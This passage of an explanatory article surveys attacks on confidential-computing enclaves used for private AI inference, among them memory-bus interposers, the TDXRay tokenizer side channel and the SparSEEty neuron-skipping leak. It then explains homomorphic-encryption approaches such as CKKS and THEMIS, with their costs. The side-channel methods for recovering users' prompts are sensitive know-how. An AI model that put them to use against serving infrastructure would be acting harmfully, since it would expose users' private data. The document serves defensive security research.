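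Better protection for Intel's certification key wouldn't be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave, without touching the attestation system, and used it to obtain the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added Ciphertext Hiding to Zen 5 to stop the hypervisor from reading an enclave's encrypted memory, but the feature can't hide ciphertext from someone monitoring the wires that carry it. The OpenSSL code takes the same time whatever the key is, a standard precaution against side channels, but this didn't help because the leak came from the encrypted values rather than the timing.

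### Is the operator shut out or standing guard?

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 paper in which it had already said that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also refers readers to an older technical paper that excludes physical attacks.

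Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use enclaves so that users don't have to trust the operator. The vendors designed server enclaves for data centres and left physical security to whoever runs the building, usually the operator.

Intel was entitled to limit what it promises and did so years before the attacks, so a cloud provider that tells a doctor "we can't read your letter" because it uses Intel's enclaves promises more than Intel does. The enclave keeps out the host's software and an administrator who logs in remotely, but the doctor depends on the operator's locks, guards and hiring for protection against somebody with access to the memory slots. The research team advises users of enclaves to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

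The Ritual post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security, and says that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable buildings. A physical attacker would have to get equipment inside, fit it to a live server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know. This is a strong barrier for a hospital worried about criminals or one dishonest employee, but it does much less to stop the cloud company itself, or a government with power over it, from looking at the data.

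The post describes secret government orders as a greater danger than a person with an interposer. An order could compel a cloud provider to alter the firmware or the connections around the enclave, and the customer might never know. The post also suggests, as speculation, that an order to a chip maker could obtain individual processors' keys.

### Knowing where the machine is

Guards protect only the machines in their building. An attacker can buy a server, steal its certification key at home, and then forge quotes for a machine anywhere. The forgery works if the attacker can get the doctor's request sent to that machine and the doctor's device accepts every genuine Intel processor. The device therefore needs a way to tell which processors are in a guarded building.

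According to the Ritual post, Azure's evidence includes a Microsoft signature showing that the machine is in Azure, but an ordinary TDX quote from Google Cloud has no equivalent. Google publishes the firmware binaries for these machines, so someone could run the same firmware at home and get a quote that looks the same. The post reported that Google was working on a way to link a quote to Google Cloud. For Apple's users, the ledger described earlier fills this gap by listing the Google hardware in Apple's service.

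The available defences cost money, openness or time:

- *Lists of approved processors.* A device accepts a quote only from a chip on the list. Someone has to register every machine, keep the list honest and update it when hardware moves. Proof of Cloud currently relies on people to confirm which provider controls each machine, and the Ritual post doubts that this can scale. Blockchain networks that had let anyone with a valid attestation join now restrict who can run a node.
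- *Signed ownership.* With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. It is optional, the post's author was still waiting for Intel to release the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar for SEV-SNP.
- *Revocation.* Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate if it learns of the theft, but an attacker who only listens may leave no evidence in the system. An operator can also reset a processor so that it gets a new identity, which invalidates earlier ownership statements. The new keys are just as easy to steal from the same hardware.
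- *New memory encryption.* Encryption that varies with each write would remove the leak that WireTap and TEE.fail use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in current chips through an update, so this has to wait for new processors. They also say that making such encryption work for large memories needs more research.

The first two are the practical choices for a service already in use. A list of servers makes a key stolen from any other server useless, but a key stolen from a listed server still works until someone notices.

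### Reading a prompt without touching the server

*TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, describes an attack that needs no physical access. The attacker controls the host's software but can't read the virtual machine's memory. They can still observe which parts of that memory the virtual machine uses, because the host manages the memory and shares the processor's caches with the virtual machine. Together, these let the attacker locate memory accesses to within 64 bytes.

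Such a trace would be hard to interpret for most programs, but a tokenizer's is easy. A tokenizer converts text to tokens by looking up pieces of words in a large table, where each piece has its own place. A watcher who knows the layout can read the letter from the order in which places are looked up. The vocabulary is usually public, even when the model's weights are secret.

Learning the layout took about six hours, during which the attacker sent prompts of their own to the service. It stays the same until the program restarts. After that, the attacker needed to observe each victim's prompt only once. The team tested 500 single-sentence questions and 500 invented personal profiles:

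| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Social Security numbers recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The similarity score is one minus the error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other divided by the length of the longer text. One common error in the addresses turned "Rosewood Ave." into "Rosewood Ave/", which is one edit in 13 characters, or a score of 92%. No reader would be misled by that error, so a score just above 90% can mean that the attacker has everything that matters.

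Hornetz and colleagues ran the attack on small models with one billion parameters each, in a virtual machine with a single processor core and no GPU. Traces from different prompts would probably be harder to separate on a busy server, which handles many prompts at once. Adding a GPU alone wouldn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. During the attack, tokenizing a question took 62 ms on average for Llama and 346 ms for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

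The attack breaks confidential computing's main promise, that a hostile host can't learn what is in the enclave. Intel excludes this kind of side channel from TDX's security goals and leaves software developers to defend against it. In November 2025, the team told Intel and six companies involved in private AI, including Apple, Google and Meta, about the attack. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says software inside the enclave can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance not to let secrets determine which memory a program uses.

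That is correct, but ordinary tokenizers don't work that way, so developers have to replace them. Hornetz and colleagues argue that removing the side channels altogether requires hardware changes. For example, Intel could let a virtual machine forbid the host from blocking and unblocking its memory while it runs. Many virtual machines don't need the host to be able to do this.

### A tokenizer that hides its lookups

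*Oblivious RAM*, or ORAM, arranges data so that the memory locations a program accesses reveal nothing about which item it is looking up. Hornetz and colleagues tried an ORAM-style table and found that lookups took between 52 and 369 times as long. They considered this acceptable for short prompts, since each lookup still took only microseconds. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the slowdown is not acceptable for real services. In their tests, a well-tuned version of the same approach made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't see memory accesses, made it 632 times slower.

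OTRO builds on square-root ORAM, an older and simpler design. The program stores its table in a secret random order and visits each place at most once before reshuffling. It keeps the entries it has fetched in a small private store, which it searches in full on every lookup. If the requested entry is already in the store, the program visits a dummy place instead, so every lookup looks the same from outside.

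The standard design has to pause to reshuffle a table of *N* entries after about √*N* lookups. Llama 3.2's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so the design would pause about every 358 lookups, or several times for a two-page letter. Lee and colleagues avoid most of this waiting because a tokenizer's tables never change, so OTRO can keep several copies in different random orders and reshuffle a used copy while the others stay in use. OTRO also splits a long prompt into chunks, so that the GPU can process one chunk while the processor tokenizes the next.

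On an H100 with a TDX virtual machine, OTRO matched the ordinary waiting time for the first token with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on prompts of realistic length. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model tested, isn't among them, perhaps because a small model finishes its part too quickly to hide the extra work. OTRO also protects the step that turns the answer's tokens back into text, and this adds no measurable delay between tokens. The main drawbacks are the memory needed for the extra copies and the work of replacing a standard component.

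The host can still see how long the prompt is. A provider can hide the exact length by padding prompts to a few standard lengths. The tokenizer is part of the serving software, so attestation can show users whether an enclave runs a protected tokenizer, provided someone has checked the measured code.

### A leak inside the model

Hiding the tokenizer's lookups doesn't help if the model's own memory accesses depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacked a technique for running models faster on ordinary processors. In some models, most of a layer's *neurons*, the units that make up the network, output zero for any given token. The serving software saves time by not reading those neurons' weights, so which weights it reads depends on the token.

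As in TDXRay, the attacker controls the host of a TDX virtual machine. The attacker also needs a copy of the model's weights, but doesn't have to send any prompts to the service. Jo and colleagues watched 100 neurons in the first layer and recorded only whether each was active. They then guessed the text one word at a time, using their copy of the model to generate likely next words and taking the first one that would activate the same neurons.

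The attack recovered both prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95. BLEU measures how closely the word sequences of two texts match, with 1 being a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the service by 3.7–7.2%. Private fine-tuning didn't prevent the attack. When the service added a small set of weights that the attacker didn't have, the attack still worked by watching 400 neurons.

The result applies to fewer services than TDXRay. The attack targeted PowerInfer, a serving program that skips inactive neurons, running without a GPU in a virtual machine with one user. A model that reads all its weights for every token doesn't leak in this way. The simplest defence is to turn off neuron skipping, which slows answers. Jo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which skipping inactive neurons cut computation by 32% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Intel's general advice also supports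 turning it off, since skipping neurons makes memory accesses depend on the secret text.

### Flaws that vendors can patch

Some weaknesses are ordinary mistakes in the vendors' code. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes two in the TDX module, the Intel software that separates virtual machines from the host. CVE-2025-27572 might let a malicious virtual machine extract the module's secret memory one bit at a time, and CVE-2025-32467 could disclose a limited amount of information. Intel published an advisory for each. Because of flaws like these, a device should require a minimum firmware version.

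Patches don't always stop an attack. Researchers found ways to run a TDX virtual machine one instruction at a time, which makes its behaviour much easier to observe. Intel added a defence in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. *TDXploit* then showed how to predict that defence and step through a program with over 99.99% accuracy, which is higher than without the defence. Hornetz and colleagues report that each step takes about 3.7 ms, which makes the attack slow and easy to detect, and that Intel has announced plans for a fix.

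NVIDIA's side of the system has had less outside scrutiny, partly because so much of it is closed. Gu and colleagues presented their study of the H100 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, in 2026. Besides the readable registers and the exposed bookkeeping data described earlier, they found several weaknesses in how the processor and GPU coordinate their work:

- The host can change the markers that show which control commands are waiting, and so reorder, repeat or skip commands, although it can't alter what they contain.
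- Large transfers through the GPU's control processor take longer than small ones, which can reveal their size.
- The signals that confirm the wiping of GPU memory have no protection, so the host could tamper with them.
- One command queue sits unprotected in shared memory. An attacker might redirect it to other commands, but a signature check may stop the GPU from running them.

None of this recovered a prompt or a model's weights, and Gu and colleagues tested only one GPU at a time. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data and disguising the timing. They couldn't determine whether the same problems affect CUDA's own command traffic, which carries most of the commands for running a model.

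The GPU also depends on the virtual machine that controls it. Gu and colleagues list a dozen studies since 2022 that found flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX and point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine gets past the GPU's protection too. A hospital that buys a confidential GPU service therefore needs to ask how quickly the provider installs firmware updates for the processor as well as those from NVIDIA.

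## Running a model on data that stays encrypted

Most attacks on enclaves work because the enclave holds either the discharge letter in plaintext or a key that can expose it. With homomorphic encryption, the server holds neither but can still compute on the encrypted letter.

### A scheme to check by hand

The user has a secret number, *s* = 7. To encrypt a digit *m*, the user's device picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, called the noise. It then calculates

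b = a × s + 100 × m + e (mod 1000)

Here "mod 1000" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1000, which is called the modulus. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*).

| Digit *m* | *a* | *e* | Calculation | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 123 | 2 | 861 + 300 + 2 = 1163 | (123, 163) |
| 2 | 450 | −1 | 3150 + 200 − 1 = 3349 | (450, 349) |

Suppose the server has to double the 3 and add the 2. It doubles both numbers in the ciphertext of 3 and adds those in the ciphertext of 2, which gives (696, 675). To decrypt this, the user multiplies 696 by the secret to get 4872 and subtracts that from 675. The result is −4197, or 803 mod 1000. Dividing by 100 and rounding gives 8, the right answer. The extra 3 in 803 is the combined noise, 2 × 2 − 1.

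Noise builds up as the server computes. If the server adds 25 encryptions of 0 to an encryption of 3, the answer should still be 3. But if each of the 26 ciphertexts has a noise of 2, the total noise is 52, and the user gets 352, which rounds to 4.

The toy scheme offers no real protection. An attacker who knows both digits and that the noise is at most 3 in either direction can try all 1,000 possible secrets. Seven of them fit the ciphertext of 3, and of those, only the number 7 also fits the ciphertext of 2.

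### Why a real secret is hard to find

Real schemes replace *s* with a long list of secret numbers and *a* with an equally long list of random ones:

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + scaled message + e (mod q)

If there were no noise, an attacker who knew enough messages could find the secrets by solving simultaneous equations with school algebra. Each step of that algebra enlarges the errors that noise introduces, until they are too large to recover the answer. Cryptographers call the problem of finding the secrets despite the noise *learning with errors*, or LWE.

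The best attacks turn LWE into a problem about *lattices*, which are infinite grids of regularly spaced points. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) explains that breaking a scheme can sometimes amount to finding a short vector in a lattice. In the toy example, an attacker who knows the digits can subtract 300 and 200 from the two *b* values, which leaves the point (863, 149). Without noise, each possible secret *s* would give a point (123*s*, 450*s*) mod 1000, and these points belong to a lattice. Subtracting the point for *s* = 7, (861, 150), from the attacker's point leaves the short vector (2, −1), which is the noise. Finding the nearest lattice point is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for many hundreds of dimensions.

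The schemes fast enough for neural networks use a variant called Ring-LWE, which replaces the lists with polynomials. This saves space and time but gives the lattice extra structure that an attacker might exploit. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) noted that decades of attempts to break lattice schemes with ordinary computers had failed, but that researchers had studied quantum attacks much less.

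In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, says the algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE in time that grows as n^O(log n), where *n* is the ring degree (the number of coefficients in each polynomial). This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. The algorithm still can't practically break the new encryption standards from NIST, the US standards agency, because even the smallest versions would require far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

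CKKS, the homomorphic scheme most used for neural networks, may be at greater risk than the standardised schemes because the algorithm's advantage grows with the ring degree. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives degrees of 256, 512 and 1,024 for the standardised schemes, while CKKS typically uses 65,536. CIRG's cost estimate covers only the standardised schemes. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, says CKKS is affected. GSW, a much slower homomorphic scheme based on plain LWE, is not affected.

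None of this lets an operator read a CKKS ciphertext today. The algorithm needs a large quantum computer, and Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. CIRG mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. Their running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). An operator could store ciphertexts now and decrypt them if a practical attack appears, so the risk is greater for medical records than for questions that won't matter next year. The weaknesses in other cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice results.

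### What a server can do with CKKS

CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, stores decimals instead of the toy's whole digits. It treats the noise as a small error instead of rounding it away, so 803 would decode to 8.03. Neural networks can tolerate small errors like this.

CKKS also packs many numbers into one ciphertext. The user's device applies a variant of the Fourier transform to a list of numbers, multiplies the results by a large scale factor (the toy's factor is 100) and rounds them to get the coefficients of a polynomial. Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, give a typical ring degree of 65,536, which provides 32,768 places, or *slots*, for numbers. The server can then do the following:

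| Operation | Effect on the packed numbers | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two lists, slot by slot | Very little |
| Multiplication by a plaintext | Multiplies each slot by a number the server knows | One level |
| Multiplication of two ciphertexts | Multiplies two encrypted lists, slot by slot | One level, plus a key switch |
| Rotation | Shifts the list, so [1, 2, 3, 4] becomes [2, 3, 4, 1] | A key switch |
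| Bootstrapping | Leaves the numbers almost unchanged | A lot of time, but it restores levels |

The toy example also shows what a *level* is. Once the user removes the secret part, the ciphertext of 3 gives 302 and the ciphertext of 2 gives 199. Their product is 60,098, which represents 6 at a scale of 10,000, with a noise of 98. This doesn't fit under a modulus of 1,000, so the scheme has to start with a larger one. After multiplying, the server *rescales* by dividing everything, including the modulus, by 100. The value becomes about 601, which represents 6 at the original scale.

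If the toy's modulus started at 10,000,000, rescaling would reduce it to 100,000 after one multiplication and 1,000 after another, leaving no room for a third, so the toy would have two levels. Levels limit how many multiplications the server can do in sequence, but not how many it can do in parallel. Calculating *x*⁸ takes three levels, because the server can square *x*, then square the result twice more.

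Multiplying two ciphertexts leaves a term containing *s*². A *key switch* turns the result back into an ordinary ciphertext using an evaluation key, which the user's device creates and sends to the server. This key does not let the server decrypt anything. Rotations need key switches too, with a different key for each distance.

When the levels run out, the server has to bootstrap. If it takes the toy ciphertext (696, 675) and treats the modulus as 10,000,000, decrypting gives 675 − 4872 = −4197, which is the correct value, 803, minus 5 × 1,000. The larger modulus provides new levels, but the server has to remove the multiple of 1,000 without seeing it. CKKS bootstrapping does this by using the ciphertext to evaluate a polynomial that approximates taking a remainder. This adds a little error and uses some of the new levels, so the starting modulus has to be large enough to leave levels for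 useful work.

A larger modulus also makes the secret easier to find unless the ring degree grows with it. Garimella and colleagues give about 1,500 bits as a typical modulus for a degree of 65,536 and *128-bit security*, meaning that the best known attack takes around 2^128 steps. A fresh ciphertext of that size is about 25 MB, although the 32,768 numbers inside it would fit in 64 KB in a 16-bit format that models often use. Lattice encryption needs far less space when nobody has to compute on the ciphertext. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives a figure of 2,272 bytes for agreeing on a TLS key with one of the new lattice-based standards.

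### A transformer layer, step by step

Most chat models are *transformers*, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, *attention* lets tokens draw on information from earlier ones, and a *feed-forward network* then processes each token separately. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The table covers the case where the text is encrypted and the weights are not.

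| Step in the layer | What the server calculates | Form under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, before attention and again before the feed-forward network | Divides each token's numbers by their typical size | Polynomial |
| Queries, keys and values | Multiplies each token's numbers by three weight matrices | Ciphertext × plaintext |
| Attention scores | Compares each token's query with the keys | Ciphertext × ciphertext |
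| Softmax | Turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 | Polynomials, in several rounds |
| Mixing | Combines the values according to those shares | Ciphertext × ciphertext |
| Attention output | Multiplies by another weight matrix | Ciphertext × plaintext |
| Feed-forward network | Multiplies by three more matrices and applies SiLU, a curved function | Mostly ciphertext × plaintext, with a polynomial for SiLU |

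Multiplying by a matrix is awkward because CKKS works slot by slot, while each result combines numbers from many slots. One method multiplies the encrypted list by a row of weights, then totals the products by rotating and adding. If the products are [1, 2, 3, 4], rotating by two slots and adding gives [4, 6, 4, 6], and rotating that by one slot and adding gives [10, 10, 10, 10]. The server repeats this for every row.

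It is usually faster to work along the matrix's diagonals. Suppose the weights are

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |

and the encrypted list is [5, 6]. The server multiplies the list by the main diagonal, [1, 4], to get [5, 24]. It rotates the list to [6, 5] and multiplies by the other diagonal, [2, 3], to get [12, 15]. Adding the two gives [17, 39], the correct product.

A large matrix has thousands of diagonals, but the server doesn't need a separate rotation for each one. It can produce 100 different shifts from ten small rotations and ten large ones, and it can shift the plaintext weights beforehand with almost no computation. For one feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 8B, Garimella and colleagues counted 24,579 rotations with the row method and 272 with the diagonal method, which also uses one level instead of two.

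### Functions that have to become polynomials

CKKS can only add and multiply, so it cannot directly calculate an exponential, a division or a square root. Instead, the server evaluates a polynomial that stays close to the function over a chosen range. Outside that range, the polynomial can be badly wrong. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is a fair substitute for e^*x* near zero. At *x* = −0.5 it gives 0.625 (the true value is 0.607), but at *x* = −6 it gives 13 (the true value is 0.002).

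A wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial, which needs more multiplications and usually more levels. Fan and colleagues use a standard bound for THEMIS, their encrypted version of Llama 3 8B, under which the required degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. Because the server applies the same polynomial to every slot, one unusually large number increases the computation for all of them.

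Language models regularly produce such outliers. Some come from special tokens at the start of the text, which later tokens attend to heavily. Earlier work on an encrypted Llama 2 dealt with these by adding a fixed prefix to every prompt. Because the prefix contains nothing private, the server can process it once in plaintext and reuse the result.

Other outliers appear in the same few of a token's 4,096 numbers, layer after layer. A method called QuaRot spreads them out by mixing the numbers together. For example, it could turn the vector [8, 0, 0, 0] into [4, 4, 4, 4], which has the same magnitude but half the maximum. Changing the neighbouring weights to match keeps the model's answer the same. Fan and colleagues make these changes before the server receives any request, so the changes add no computation on encrypted data.

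Softmax needs more than a single polynomial. The usual calculation raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. THEMIS first divides the scores by 2^*k* to bring them into a small range, approximates the exponentials there, and then restores the original scale with *k* rounds of an exact identity:

Softmax(2x)ᵢ = Softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(x)ⱼ²

If the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, their squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52. Dividing each square by that total gives about 0.69 and 0.31, the same shares the server would get by doubling the scores at the start. Most layers in THEMIS need two rounds, enough for 128 scores spread over a range of about 19, but the last layer needs five. The division in each round uses another polynomial, so more rounds require more bootstrapping.

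Ordinary software subtracts the largest score before calculating softmax, but the server can't identify which encrypted score is largest. THEMIS instead subtracts a limit that Fan and colleagues estimated from sample text. They set the ranges for its other functions similarly, by measuring the extremes in each layer and widening them by a factor of 1.2.

These ranges seem fairly stable for general text. Fan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles with ordinary web pages and found that large values were typically the same size for both, although some layers differed. Neither collection is much like a discharge letter full of drug names and laboratory results. If such a letter pushed a value too far out of range, the model could produce nonsense, and the server couldn't detect the error because it can't read the value.

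Designers can also lower the degree by accepting less accurate polynomials. Fan and colleagues began with a maximum error of 2^−12, or about 0.0002, and tested how far they could raise it for each function before the model's predictions suffered. For SiLU they could raise it to about 0.02, which reduced the average degree from 64 to 23. But the total degree of all the polynomials fell by only 7%, because most of it comes from normalisation and the divisions in softmax.

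Replacing the functions with polynomials raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. The increase is small, but the test used only eight short passages and ran the polynomials on unencrypted data. The paper has only a placeholder for the perplexity under encryption. In a separate test, three encrypted runs of the same prompt all gave the expected next token.

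A designer can also remove a function. Garimella and colleagues trained GPT-2 with and without GeLU, a function similar to SiLU, on computer code. Without GeLU, the encrypted feed-forward network ran 4.2 times faster. Removing it also let them merge the matrices on either side, which raised the total speedup to 11.5 times. But perplexity rose from 2.69 to 3.34, and anyone using an existing model this way would have to retrain it. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS with TFHE, a scheme that can look up a function's value in a table as part of bootstrapping.

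### The letter's route through THEMIS

Fan and colleagues published THEMIS in September 2026 and tested it on prompts of 128 tokens, which would cover only the opening of the two-page letter. The doctor's device first splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's *embedding*, the list of 4,096 numbers that represents the token at the start of the model. Llama 3's embedding table takes up about 1 GB in a 16-bit format, so the device has to store a noticeable part of the model. The device then encrypts the embeddings and sends them to the server with the evaluation keys.

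With THEMIS, the server runs all 32 layers without contacting the device again, then returns a single encrypted result for the device to decrypt. Some other cryptographic methods require the server to exchange messages throughout the calculation with the device, or with a second server that doesn't collude with the first.

During the run, the server sees the number of tokens and how long the work takes. THEMIS treats the model's weights as public. Because the device does the tokenizing, the server does no table lookups like those that revealed prompts in the TDX attack. The server can't tell which neurons are inactive, so it can't skip them, and it carries out the same operations for every letter of the same length.

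The encryption settings in THEMIS need checking before anyone uses the system for patients. It has the typical ring degree of 65,536 but a modulus of about 2,200 bits, much larger than the 1,500 bits that Garimella and colleagues associate with 128-bit security, so its security is probably below that level.

### Why the layout matters so much

Most of the design work in THEMIS is deciding which number goes in which slot of a ciphertext. Each ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, so 128 tokens of 4,096 numbers each fill 16 ciphertexts. If one step leaves its results in an order that the next step can't use, the server has to rearrange them with rotations and extra multiplications.

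Fan and colleagues started by adapting THOR, a system for running BERT, a smaller model, on encrypted data. When they timed one layer, they found that matrix multiplication took about three quarters of the total. Less than 9% of that time went on the multiplying itself. Almost two thirds went on arranging the model's weights and encoding them as polynomials, even though the weights aren't secret and never change.

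The server has to encode the weights again during each request, rather than once in advance, because the encoded weights don't fit in the GPU's memory. The THOR-style layout needs 425,984 encoded pieces for each layer. Even at the minimum size of half a megabyte each, one layer would take up more than 200 GB, and the GPU has 80 GB.

In THEMIS, ciphertexts that hold different groups of tokens share the same internal arrangement, so the server can encode a diagonal of weights once and use it on all of them. This cuts the number of encodings to a sixteenth for some matrices and an eighth for others, compared with encoding each diagonal again for every use. Preparing the weights fell from 73% to 20% of the time spent on these multiplications.

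Attention needs a different arrangement because both sides of its multiplications are encrypted. THEMIS lines up the queries, keys and values beforehand, so that the scores come out in an order softmax can use and the shares are ready to multiply the values. Calculating the scores became 29 times faster. Normalisation and layout conversion became slower, but they are small parts of the work, and the whole run was 4.5 times faster than with the THOR-style layout. The comparison may favour THEMIS somewhat, because the baseline was designed for BERT's much smaller matrices and was likely to struggle with Llama 3.

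Writing a summary creates another layout problem. Once the model has read the prompt, it processes one new token at a time, and that token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the other slots with copies of the same numbers, so that one multiplication can replace several. It also keeps an encrypted KV cache. Because keys and values take part in different multiplications, the system packs the keys of several tokens into one ciphertext but spreads each token's values over several ciphertexts. The server can then add each new token to the cache without rearranging what is already there.

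## What encrypted inference costs and leaves unprotected

Better data layouts and software have cut the time to process a short encrypted prompt from nearly half an hour to about a minute and a half on one GPU. Generating an answer of a few hundred tokens still takes hours.

### One pass over a short prompt

Fan and colleagues timed THEMIS on a single H100. The server took 366.4 seconds to run 128 encrypted tokens through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for the THOR-style baseline on the same GPU with the same encryption settings. Both figures cover only the server's work, not tokenizing, encryption or uploading on the doctor's device.

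*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran the same model on the same number of tokens in 370 seconds on one H100. That is no faster than THEMIS, but Cerium's settings target 128-bit security, which THEMIS probably falls short of. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to 94.5 seconds on one H100. Its compiler measures how long each operation takes on a particular machine, then plans where each piece of work runs and which data stay in GPU memory.

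Adding GPUs speeds up encrypted inference less than proportionally. With eight H100s, TurboFHE took 25.3 seconds, which was 3.7 times faster than with one but used more than twice as much GPU time per prompt. The speedup is limited because bootstrapping steps in softmax and normalisation must run one after another, and the GPUs must exchange large ciphertexts. *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which sending 1,024 tokens from one GPU to another takes 2 MB in plaintext and about 1.3 GB under encryption.

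Jayashankar and colleagues measured an unencrypted pass at 0.03 seconds on an H100, which makes THEMIS about 12,000 times slower than ordinary inference and TurboFHE about 3,000 times slower. A well-tuned server would probably beat 0.03 seconds. The model's weights take up about 16 GB and the H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s, so the lower limit is about 5 ms. If an ordinary pass takes 5–10 ms, THEMIS is roughly 37,000 to 73,000 times slower and TurboFHE 9,000 to 19,000 times slower. These estimates probably understate the difference in cost, because an ordinary server can process many users' requests in the same pass.

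Encrypted inference also needs a lot of memory. The weights of Llama 3 8B would fill 112 TB in the form that CKKS requires. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to 982 GB by exploiting repeated patterns. That is still far more than a GPU can hold, so the server has to keep moving weights in and out of GPU memory.

The doctor's device also has to create evaluation keys and upload them to the server. These keys typically come to 10–50 GB, and uploading 20 GB over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about 27 minutes. The device needs to do this only once, but the server has to store a separate set of keys for every user.

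Several research groups have designed chips for homomorphic encryption. On the smaller workloads that Jayashankar and colleagues compared, eight B200 GPUs roughly matched one such design, CraterLake, and took 4.4 times as long as the fastest, Cinnamon-8. The figures for the custom chips come from simulations. According to the same paper, these designs can't run a model like Llama 3 8B because they can't fetch data from the host's memory during a computation.

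### Longer texts and whole answers

A two-page letter has far more than 128 tokens, and longer inputs take more time because attention compares every token with the others. Gong and colleagues ran BERT-Base on four A100s. The model is about a seventieth the size of Llama 3 8B, and it classifies text but can't write a summary. Encrypted inference took 192.8 seconds for 128 tokens, 544.2 seconds for 512 and 5,036.1 seconds (84 minutes) for 2,048.

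Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, processed 4,096 tokens with Llama 2 7B but encrypted only the last 128. This works for a short private question after a long public document, but not for a discharge letter, which is private almost from the first word.

If a GPU costs $3 an hour and THEMIS repeats its full pass for every token, a 300-token answer would take 300 × 366.4 seconds, or about 30 hours, and cost about $92. This estimate is slightly low because it ignores the growing length of the text. At TurboFHE's speed on one H100, the same method would take just under eight hours and cost about $24.

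A server with an encrypted KV cache doesn't have to repeat the full pass for each token. Cachemir, by Yu and colleagues, takes 1.61 minutes per token for Llama 3 8B on one A100. They got this figure by timing the parts of the model separately and adding up the times. At that rate, 300 tokens would also take about eight hours. So a cached step in Cachemir takes about as long as a full 128-token pass in TurboFHE, although Cachemir used an older GPU and a 512-token text.

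The reason is mostly bootstrapping (refreshing a ciphertext), which takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that Cachemir spends on each layer. Bootstrapping takes just as long when the ciphertext holds only one token.

ROSETTA, the hybrid of CKKS and TFHE, reduces another part of the delay. Softmax computes exponentials of many numbers at once, which suits CKKS, then divides by a single total with a wide range, which suits a lookup table in TFHE. Moving only the division to TFHE cut the time for one softmax over 1,024 scores from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds. Yu and colleagues report that whole decoding steps ran 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than with Cachemir. If that speedup held for the 300-token answer, generating it would take roughly four to five and a half hours.

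| System | Model and encrypted text | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEMIS (Fan and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| Cerium (Jayashankar and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 370 s |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 43 s |
| TurboFHE (You and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
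| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per output token |
| Cachemir (Yu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, one output token | One A100 | 97 s |
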